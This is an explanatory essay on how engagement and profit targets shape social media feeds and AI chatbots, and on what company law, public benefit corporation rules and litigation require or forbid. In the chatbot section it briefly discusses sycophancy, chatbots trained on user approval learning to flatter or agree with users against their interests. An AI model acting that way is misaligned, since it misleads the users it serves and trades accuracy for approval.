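# Engagement and Profit Targets in AI Systems: What the Law Requires and Forbids

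## What is an optimisation target, and how can law reach it?

An optimisation target is the quantity that a developer trains, tunes or selects a software system to increase. Social media feeds run on recommender systems, which select and order the items each user sees. Their targets are mostly measures of use, such as minutes watched, comments written and days on which a person opens the app. The targets of AI chatbots come largely from people's judgements of answers, but the company can also use measures of use later, when it decides which version to offer.

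For a long time, legal disputes about online platforms were mostly about content, such as who is liable for a defamatory post. A dispute about an optimisation target concerns something the company itself built. *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design* (Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, 2026), a primer for judges, defines content as the material that users and advertisers upload, and design as how the platform ranks, recommends, displays or withholds that material. An optimisation target is part of design. The primer received funding from the American Association for Justice, an association of the lawyers who bring such suits. Not all courts accept its distinction, but it accurately describes where the target belongs.

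### Metrics and proxies

An engagement metric is a measure of use, such as time spent, clicks, messages sent or return visits. Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, defines it slightly more narrowly as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. A company can track a metric, such as average session length, on a dashboard without optimising for it. The metric becomes a target once engineers train a model to raise it or managers pick the version that scores highest on it.

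A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Engagement causes confusion because it is a proxy for two things. It stands in for the company's interests, since an engaged user is more likely to come back and see more advertisements, and for what the user wants. It may be a good proxy for the first and a bad one for the second. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) calls engagement behaviours "(at best) indirect proxies" for the values that users state when asked. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein says platforms use engagement because it is easy to measure. Whether the gap between engagement and users' stated values harms anyone is a separate, empirical question.

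### From a business goal to a ranked feed

Most large platforms depend on advertising revenue. According to Costello and colleagues, the platform holds an instant auction whenever a user scrolls, and its software picks the winning advertisement based on the bid and the predicted chance that this user will respond. The longer users stay in the app, the more auctions the platform can hold and the more behaviour it can record to improve its predictions.

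Narayanan explains that companies don't train the feed directly on revenue because revenue, like a user's lasting satisfaction, gives almost no guidance on which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. Nobody can trace next year's income back to one video, whereas engagement gives feedback on every item. So the company turns its business goal into a product metric that a team can move, and the team turns that metric into something a model can predict.

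The choice of metric affects which content a system promotes. Until 2012 YouTube optimised for click-through rate, the share of people who click on a video when they see it. Misleading and sexualised thumbnails spread because they attracted clicks, and YouTube switched to expected watch time, which credits a video that people abandon after a minute with only that minute. YouTube's business goal presumably stayed the same, but the new proxy for it favoured different kinds of video.

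Inside the feed, the work goes roughly as follows. A fast first step cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates or so. A machine-learned model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on, mostly from how similar users behaved with similar posts. A formula combines the estimates:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

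The feed shows the posts with the highest scores first. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company usually set the weights. An invented example with two posts and two actions shows how much the weights can change the order of posts. In each pair of weights, the first applies to a like and the second to a comment.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with weights 1 and 15 | Score with weights 1 and 5 |
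|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50 | 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 |

With a comment weight of 15, post B outscores post A, 0.50 to 0.35. With a weight of 5, post A leads, 0.25 to 0.20. The posts tie at a weight of 7.5. Somebody changed only the comment weight between the two columns, and the posts and the reader stayed the same.

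Facebook has made edits of this kind. In 2018 it adopted a measure called "meaningful social interactions", and Narayanan reconstructed the formula from the company's public descriptions and from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, which Narayanan thinks probably rewarded divisive posts, though this is not clear from the leaked documents. The formula also multiplied the total by a score for how close the viewer was to the person posting. Narayanan reads this as a deliberate attempt to favour friends and family, even if that somewhat reduced short-term engagement. A company can therefore write values other than engagement into a ranking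 formula by hand.

X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public example. It describes its ranking score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. On 13 August 2026, it published more of the code that determines a post's visibility. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X said it wanted people to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair". In *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger who went through the release with AI help counted about sixty predicted actions. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234.

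The weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Many users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to matter at all. To take invented figures again, a 10 per cent chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score, while a one-in-10,000 chance of a report subtracts about 0.02. Anyone who wants to put a ranking weight before a court has to take these probabilities into account, because the ratio of two weights is a poor guide to their actual influence.

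Published weights also go out of date. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to win a reaction, and that X had therefore changed the weight the month before. By his account, which appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), posts from friends got a "15x boost" on the reply predictor. By the blogger's reading of the code, X added 15 to the base weight of 5 when two users follow each other, which makes the weight four times the usual figure. By early December, Mick (2026), another user reading the code with AI help, put the weight of a like at 0.708 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Both are outsiders' readings, so the exact figures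 deserve some caution, but companies undisputedly adjust these weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* (2023) explains that the code Twitter first published in 2023 did not contain the formula. Engineers changed the weights so frequently that they stored them separately, and the company had to release them on their own. A regulator who had demanded only "the algorithm" would therefore have missed the weights, which mattered most.

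After computing the sum, X's code lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. People then react to what they see, their reactions become new training data, and creators make more of what did well. The behaviour that a user or a court eventually observes results from this whole loop.

### The launch decision as a target

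A quantity can work as a target without appearing in any formula. Before a platform adopts a change, it usually runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a random group of users, keeps the old one for another group, and compares the results. The measure it uses to choose between the versions then shapes the product.

Narayanan recounts that in early 2021 Facebook trained models to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world", so that it could show them less. The first model worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. Someone reading the ranking code would have seen an effort to reduce harmful posts, but would have needed the test results to learn that the drop in app use had limited it.

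The length of the test matters too. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a short test and a year-long test would have led to opposite designs, even though the nominal target was the same.

Companies have begun to hand this cycle of adjusting and testing to AI. Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe an agent at Meta, built on a language model, that resets parts of a live recommender every three days. On a video service it decides how many candidates each source of videos may contribute. It looks at recent statistics and at its own past decisions, proposes new settings, and learns from A/B tests on measures such as watch time and viewing sessions. The paper writes the task as a formula, here slightly simplified:

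choose the settings s that maximise J(s), subject to c(s) ≤ B

Here J is the business objective, "which we take to be engagement", c is the running cost and B is a fixed budget. Azhar and colleagues report higher engagement at no extra serving cost on the video service. On a second platform, the operator set the agent to cut costs instead, and it did so while holding engagement steady. The method works with any objective the operator supplies. A human still supervises, but the plan is for automatic guardrails to take over as confidence grows. With fewer employees deciding on any given change, a court may find fewer revealing emails, but the company will have had to write down exactly what it wanted.

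### How a chatbot acquires a target

A chatbot generates text rather than ranking existing posts. Its developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, which gives the model fluency and knowledge. Later stages determine which of the many possible answers the model tends to give, and any of them can introduce an optimisation target.

The classic method uses human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice. In the usual version, a one-point lead means that a rater would prefer that answer about 73 per cent of the time. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The target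 here is predicted approval, a proxy for helpfulness. Developers also use automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs, and ratings by other AI models working from written principles, so human approval is rarely the whole target.

Ordinary users supply a second kind of rating when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, but they come only from people who bother to press the button, and those people judge the answer before they have acted on the advice. The position paper *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) argues that a system trained to maximise approval may learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

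A/B tests and release decisions can select for engagement in chatbots much as they do in feeds. If a company trains three candidate models with no engagement data and releases the one whose test users came back most often the following week, it has selected for return visits. There would be no record of this in the training files, and the engineers could truthfully say that they never trained the model on engagement.

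A chatbot's optimisation target is therefore harder to identify than a feed's. A feed has a table of weights that someone can in principle read, whereas a chatbot's target may be spread across the instructions to raters, a reward model that nobody can read directly, and the minutes of a launch meeting. A law that covers only "ranking" or "training" would miss some of these.

### Where law comes in

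Legal rules can meet a target in five main ways:

- Law may push a firm towards a target, as some people believe the duties of directors to shareholders do with profit.
- It may forbid a target outright, for instance by barring a company from tuning a chatbot to maximise the time that children spend with it.
- It may ban features that serve a target, such as autoplay or a feed that never ends, and leave the target itself alone.
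- It may require a company to disclose its targets or to assess the risks they create.
- And it may treat internal metrics as evidence of fault, so that a memo celebrating longer sessions among teenagers helps to show what the company knew and wanted.

In the formula from Meta's paper, a ban on a target changes J, the thing the company maximises, while a ban on a feature only adds another condition next to the budget. The system then maximises the same J with fewer options. X's published code contains an example of an added condition, a filter built for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that a comment above the code quotes the Brazilian statute. The filter did not change the engagement score.

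A statute is a written law passed by a legislature. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. The torts that matter most here are negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, and product liability, which holds a manufacturer responsible for a defective product. In a tort case, the claimant normally has to prove an injury and show that the defendant's conduct caused it. Consumer protection law prohibits unfair or misleading business practices, and a public authority can often enforce it without proving that any particular person was harmed. This makes it useful when a target affects millions of people but has only a small effect on each.

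An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A court may order a company to change a design. It may also order the government not to enforce a statute while a company's challenge to that statute is pending.

A bill is a proposed law and binds nobody. In the United States, a federal bill normally needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president's signature. In the European Union, the Commission proposes most laws, and the Parliament and the Council of member states then amend and adopt them, which can take years. Even an adopted law may take effect in stages, so a company may still lawfully use a target that the law will forbid later.

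## Does company law require profit to be maximised?

Courts in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, hold that directors must aim to increase the company's value for its shareholders. But they rarely examine whether an ordinary business decision achieved this, and the leading cases do not oblige a company to maximise engagement, quarterly profit or any other particular number. The common belief that directors have a legal duty to make as much money as they can for shareholders is therefore about half right. If they did have that duty, a company that settled for less engagement than its feed or chatbot could attract would risk a lawsuit from its own investors.

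Shareholder primacy is the view that directors must run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit. It rests on fiduciary duty, the legal duty of someone entrusted with another's interests to serve those interests with loyalty and care. Directors owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders but not to users, though some scholars think AI providers should owe it to them.

### The cases behind the claim

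The case usually cited for a duty to maximise profit is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Supreme Court of Michigan decided in 1919. Henry Ford's company had a large cash surplus, and he stopped paying special dividends so that he could cut the price of cars, build a huge plant and employ more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares and had a rival car business, sued. The court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it let Ford go ahead with the plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts. Laster (2024), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, noted in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that people both praise and criticise the Ford decision for stating the duty so plainly.

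*eBay v. Newmark* (2010), from the same Delaware court, is closer to the modern internet business. Craigslist charged for only a few kinds of classified advertisement, and the two men who controlled it wanted to keep it that way. eBay owned a little over a quarter of the shares. To prevent eBay from ever gaining control, the two men adopted a plan that would dilute the stake of anyone who bought too many shares. They defended the plan as protecting the site's culture of public service. The court struck it down, holding that because they had chosen a for-profit company with an outside investor, they could not use their powers as directors to prevent it from ever being run for the shareholders' profit. The court did not order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements.

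In *Revlon* (1986), the directors of a company facing a sale favoured one bidder partly because he had promised to support the price of notes that the company had issued to investors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once the board had decided to sell, its job was to get shareholders the best price. Before that point, directors may look after creditors, employees or customers if shareholders also stand to benefit. The duty to get the best price is the closest the law comes to a plain command to maximise, and it does not cover how a company runs its product from day to day.

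### How much freedom directors have

For ordinary decisions, Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A claimant can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest. Otherwise, the court asks only whether someone could rationally have thought the decision good for shareholders.

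The rule often protects opposite decisions. In *Nemec v. Shrader*, a company was about to sell a business for roughly $700 a share. It first used a contractual right to buy out its retirees at $162.46 a share, which left $60 million more for the other shareholders. Two of the retirees sued and lost. Laster pointed out that the directors could just as lawfully have left the retirees alone, as long as they believed that employees work harder and stay longer when they see a firm treat its retirees well.

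A social media board could make a similar argument for limiting notifications, since users who don't feel pestered may stay for years. Facebook's finding that extra notifications lowered engagement over a year would support this argument. A board that preferred to send more notifications could also give a respectable business reason, and a court would probably accept either decision.

Directors also have wide freedom over timing. Delaware judges describe shareholders' money as permanent capital in a firm that may last for ever, so directors must seek long-term value, but their decisions need not pay off by any fixed date. In the *Airgas* case, the court let a board reject an offer well above the market price because the directors believed in good faith that the company was worth more. The law therefore does not force an executive to make a choice that is good for this quarter and bad for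 the next ten years.

The rule gives little protection to directors who openly say that shareholders' returns are irrelevant. Henry Ford and the owners of Craigslist both came close to saying this in court. They would have been much harder to beat if they had argued that cheap cars or free advertisements would build a more valuable business in the long run.

### Stout against Strine

Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, argued in a 2008 article and again in her 2012 book *The Shareholder Value Myth* that directors have no general duty to maximise profit. She considered the famous sentence in the Ford case an aside, since the real dispute was between a controlling owner and the minority shareholders he was treating unfairly, and the court could have settled it on that basis. *Revlon* covers only the sale of a company. The business judgment rule protects directors in their other decisions,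 and Stout saw no point in calling something a legal duty if courts will not enforce it.

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, took the other side in articles that Laster discusses. Strine accused advocates of corporate social responsibility of pretending that directors may treat other groups' welfare as an end in itself. He wrote in 2015 that, within their discretion, directors must make shareholder welfare "their sole end" and may consider other interests only as a means to it. He thought the pretence was harmful because it distracted people from the regulation that would actually protect workers, consumers and the environment.

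Separating the standard of conduct (what directors ought to do) from the standard of review (the test a judge applies afterwards) resolves much of the disagreement. Laster relies on this distinction. Strine is right about the conduct that Delaware law expects, and *eBay* is hard to explain on Stout's view. But Stout is right that directors who avoid conflicts of interest and give a plausible reason for their decisions have little to fear from review. The rule, though weakly enforced, may still influence people who take their duties seriously.

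Strine has since moved some way towards the reformers' position. In 2021 he argued that companies had used their political power to weaken the regulation he had recommended, and he called for wider use of public benefit corporations, whose directors have duties beyond profit.

### The case against Meta's directors

In 2022 James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to use shareholder primacy to challenge engagement targets. Sensible investors, he noted, spread their money over many companies, so their returns depend much more on the whole economy than on any one firm. He argued that directors therefore owe their duties to shareholders as diversified investors, and that Meta's directors must run it without damaging its shareholders' other investments. If the court found this too large a change for all companies, he proposed applying it first to those big enough to affect the whole economy.

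Economists call harm that a business imposes on outsiders, such as pollution, a negative externality. McRitchie's complaint treated the effects of engagement as harm of this kind. It alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had used his control to maximise engagement at the expense of users' safety. It cited internal reports finding that increased Instagram use worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls, and alleged that Meta had failed to act because young users were vital to its revenue. It also said that Zuckerberg had refused changes to the Facebook algorithm that would have reduced harmful effects but also reduced engagement. The complaint compared the $5 billion of safety spending cited by Meta's board with the $44 billion that the company spent on share buybacks in 2021.

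McRitchie tried to get around the business judgment rule by pointing to the defendants' holdings in Meta. Zuckerberg's stake was worth about $67.6 billion, and the company required outside directors to hold at least $750,000 of its shares. McRitchie argued that people with so much invested in one company had a conflict of interest with diversified investors, so they should have to prove that their decisions were fair.

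The defendants agreed that they managed Meta for Meta's own value and said Delaware law required them to. At this stage, the judge assumes the facts alleged are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. On 30 April 2024, Laster held that they would not and dismissed the claim permanently.

Delaware's highest court had never said outright that directors serve shareholders only as investors in that one firm, but Laster found the principle implicit in a long line of its decisions. In *Revlon*, many of the noteholders were probably also shareholders, yet the directors had no right to favour them as noteholders. Courts reviewing a merger don't ask whether the seller's shareholders also own shares in the buyer. They usually welcome a director's large shareholding rather than treat it as a conflict, because it gives the director a personal reason to raise the firm's value.

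He also doubted that McRitchie's rule would work as hoped. An investor who owns every company in an industry might do best if they all cut output and raised prices, which would leave the public worse off. He called state company law "the wrong tool for the job" of addressing harm to outsiders. Delaware cannot regulate such harm nationwide through its company law, because firms that disliked the rules would incorporate in another state. Founders who like McRitchie's idea can write it into their own company's charter, and the opinion includes suggested wording.

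Suppose a change to Meta's ranking formula to increase engagement would add $2 billion to the company's long-term value but cost the rest of the economy $3 billion. An investor who owns a slice of everything would be better off without the change. Under the ruling, directors may still make it, because they serve shareholders only as owners of Meta. But if courts would make Meta pay for $2.5 billion of the damage, the change would leave the company $500 million worse off, and the directors' duty to shareholders would become a reason to drop it.

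The ruling does not oblige Meta to keep its engagement targets, and the court did not decide whether they had harmed anyone. Laster called the idea that directors must ignore society a caricature, because a company that becomes a pariah will lose value. Meta's board could easily have defended accepting less engagement to avoid lawsuits, regulation or the loss of young users. But under the ruling, shareholders cannot force the board to consider harms that will never cost Meta money.

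### Profit is no excuse for breaking the law

Under Delaware law, a director who knowingly has the company break the law is disloyal to it, however profitable the breach. Delaware courts therefore reject the "law as price" theory, which Laster remarked "gets an F" in a class on Delaware company law. Some economists and lawyers have taken this view, which treats a fine as a price and holds that a company should break a rule whenever the profit exceeds the expected penalty.

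The duty also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. The Court of Chancery said this in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company whose employees had broken federal law. Later cases added that directors must not knowingly ignore the system's warnings. Claims for breach of this duty are hard to win, because the claimant has to show bad faith and not just poor supervision. In 2019, however, the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, after contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholders had alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

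McRitchie also brought oversight claims, arguing that Meta's board had no means of monitoring the damage to investors' other holdings. These claims failed with the rest of his case because the directors had no duty to protect those holdings. An oversight claim is stronger when it is based on an actual breach of law. In July 2025, on the second day of trial, Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders of Meta settled such a claim, in which shareholders accused them of letting Facebook violate a 2012 government order on privacy.

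If a legislature forbids companies to tune a chatbot to increase the time children spend with it, directors who knowingly approve that target, or see reports of it and do nothing, can become personally liable. Many company charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but under Delaware law a charter cannot excuse disloyalty. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money usually goes to the company, and the children would need some other claim. The oversight duty does very little to restrict a harmful target that remains lawful.

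### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. Delaware's statute requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Users are plainly among the people affected, so a board with this duty could reject a profitable engagement target for their sake, without having to argue that shareholders would eventually gain.

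The duty to balance profit against the public benefit is hard to enforce. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit, so a harmed user cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can, and they have the least reason to object to too much profit. To sue, they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Even then, directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest will win unless no person of sound judgment would have approved their decision. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report or have anyone check it unless its charter requires this.

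A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware companies have been able to do this with the approval of a simple majority of the voting shares, unless the charter requires more. Elon Musk's AI company xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

Being a public benefit corporation makes the clearest legal difference when someone wants to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the example of Twitter's sale to Musk. He says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because the price was so far above their advisers' valuation. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors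 could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Both Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. The other public benefit corporations on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller. ABC News calls the form uncharted territory for companies as large as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's charter states its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. This purpose is so broad that the company has wide leeway to decide what counts as success. It rules out no particular optimisation target, and a board could sincerely believe that getting more people to use a careful company's chatbot serves humanity.

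Anthropic therefore relies less on the balancing duty than on who chooses the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main innovation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the trustees have no financial stake and can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly control one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

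Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and thinks the trust looks more like an ordinary governance body than one devoted to AI safety. On his reading, the mission depends heavily on what the seven founders and their staff want. But ordinary investors have almost no votes they could use to demand more profit.

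OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later put its business into a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation without the caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the equity and the power to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, allowed the change on conditions. One was that on questions of safety and security the directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors therefore can't consider shareholders' profit on those questions, a restriction that goes well beyond what the statute requires. Public officials can enforce the agreement, so it doesn't depend on shareholders suing. It is less clear that the agreement covers a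 target such as daily use, unless someone can show that the target makes the product unsafe.

The conditions may not last either. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement should its terms hurt the company's stock market price.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, tried to undo the commercial structure in court. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. His main claims were breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means profiting from something one has no right to keep. According to Ruwitch (2026), he wanted up to $150 billion paid into OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, both men removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

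Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, when a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland found, after about two hours of deliberation, that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. Musk said he would appeal. The judge thought this would be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026).

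The case therefore sets no precedent on whether an AI company may give up its mission for profit, but it did leave OpenAI's new structure in place. It also shows how much depends on who can sue and when, because a donor with almost unlimited money for lawyers did not get an answer to his main question.

### Contracts, pay and the market

A contract can push a company towards profit more strongly than any fiduciary duty. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology up to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually understood as AI that matches people at most valuable work. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had privately defined AGI as systems capable of earning the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition made profit a proxy for intelligence, so OpenAI's surest way to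 free its later technology from the deal was to show that its systems could earn that much. In October 2025 the companies agreed instead that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 in any case.

Investors also used contract terms to press for the new company structure. SoftBank's 2025 commitment of up to $40 billion could have shrunk by half if OpenAI had not reorganised by the end of that year.

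Anthropic's largest contractual pressure comes from its commitments to buy computing power, and a suit over the balancing duty is a remote worry by comparison. Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of cash and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about twelve years of revenue at that quarter's rate. The company is growing fast, so the real burden is lighter than this suggests, but it can only meet the commitments by selling far more or raising more from investors.

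In the Meta case, the complaint said that executives received large grants of shares and that the company's pay schemes measured only its own financial results. Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, had made about three-quarters of her wealth by selling Meta shares. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, which depends on engagement, so an executive paid in shares gains personally when engagement rises. Delaware law treats this as a healthy alignment of executives' interests with those of shareholders.

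Stock markets add pressure through share prices. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because of its public benefit status. In November the company raised a record $81.3 billion and its shares rose on the first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Any discount evidently didn't prevent a successful sale, but one sale doesn't show how investors will react when the mission first costs them a lot of money. Investors can't vote the founders out, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise capital and to keep employees who are paid in shares.

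Legal pressure to maximise profit is strong when directors sell a conventional company, and the law can be enforced against directors who openly reject shareholders' returns as their aim. But the law puts almost no pressure on the choice of a target for a feed or a chatbot. Most of the pressure there comes from advertising revenue, competition, spending commitments and shares held by the people in charge. Zuckerberg owned 13.6 per cent of Meta's equity but controlled a majority of the votes, so no other shareholder could have removed him for accepting less engagement, and the business judgment rule would almost certainly have protected the decision.

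## When does optimising for engagement harm users?

Optimising for engagement harms users when the extra use comes from impulses they would rather not follow, and they don't see this in time to stay away. Time spent also rises when people use a product more because it has improved, which doesn't harm them, so a company can't tell from that number alone whether it is harming users. Experiments suggest that there is a gap between use and benefit, most clearly in political content, but that its average effect on how people feel is small.

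### A model of people who can't stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

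Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and whether to continue when nothing on the screen has caught the impulsive self's attention. They treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants, but the platform sees only how long the session lasts.

Write v for the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested, and W for what the same time would be worth elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability q. With probability p, the item hooks the impulsive self, and the person carries on whatever the reflective self thinks. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average:

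items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the items that follow, which add nothing but still take time.

An invented example shows how far engagement and value can come apart. Each item costs the user 2 in time.

| | Average worth of an item | Items per session | Net value of a session |
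|---|---|---|---|
| Design one | 3 | 2 | 2 × (3 − 2) = +2 |
| Design two | 1 | 10 | 10 × (1 − 2) = −10 |

A company that moves from design one to design two sees engagement rise fivefold, while the user goes from gaining 2 to losing 10.

The formulas can produce both designs. Design one has v = 3, q = 1/2 and p = 0. Design two has the same q, but v rises to 5 and p to 8/9. The user then gets two items worth 5 each, followed by an average of eight worthless ones, so the ten items are worth 1 each on average. Design two opens with better material than design one.

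A user who foresaw a loss of 10 would never open the app. Suppose the company starts from design one and raises only p. As p rises to 1/2, sessions grow from two items to three and the user's net value falls to zero. Above 1/2, the reflective self stays away and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting "cold turkey", and they prove that in this setting the p that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. Ten-item sessions can therefore continue only with users who misjudge the net value of a visit.

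Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that aims only to make its users happy, but goes wrong because it assumes that their behaviour reveals their preferences. They also show that some gripping content is good for people. If more gripping items are also more valuable, making content more gripping helps users up to a point and harms them only beyond it. The effect of features such as autoplay likewise depends on whether the platform's content is valuable to users or merely tempting.

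### Do people see it coming?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this on real phone use. The 2020 experiment involved roughly 2,000 American adults, according to Brookings' later summary, *Digital addiction*. The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use, which fell by 56 minutes a day. It stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that the earlier use had partly been habit. The researchers also let people set limits on their own future screen time. Someone who is happy with their use has no reason to limit it, but people given this option used their phones substantially less.

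Allcott and colleagues estimated from these responses that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. They also found that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their lack of self-control, which is the kind of misjudgement design two depends on. Participants seemed to benefit from the changes. *Hooked on your smartphone?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate.

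The 31 per cent estimate comes from an economic model and depends on its assumptions. "Addiction" here means use beyond what people would choose with full self-control, which is much broader than a medical diagnosis. By this estimate, people apparently do want about two-thirds of their use. The experiment also didn't vary how feeds were ranked, so it can't show how much of the unwanted use comes from optimisation and how much from having a phone within reach.

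### The work of steering a feed

A user who does see the problem might try to train the feed by ignoring tempting items and rewarding good ones. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much patience this takes. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. These songs keep the person listening for longer, so a system that maximises engagement tends to play them. To change this, the listener has to refuse songs they would have quite enjoyed and hope that the system learns.

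Refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead. In the hard case, where other listeners' tastes keep the distracting songs as the default, the number of rounds that the user has to take into account must exceed

reward from the good item / (reward from the good item − reward from the tempting item)

If calm music is worth 10 to the listener and the singer is worth 5, the listener must think at least two rounds ahead to steer the system. If the singer is worth 9, the listener must think at least ten rounds ahead. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is almost as good as the right one. A user who doesn't think that far ahead goes along with the system and ends up serving its objective.

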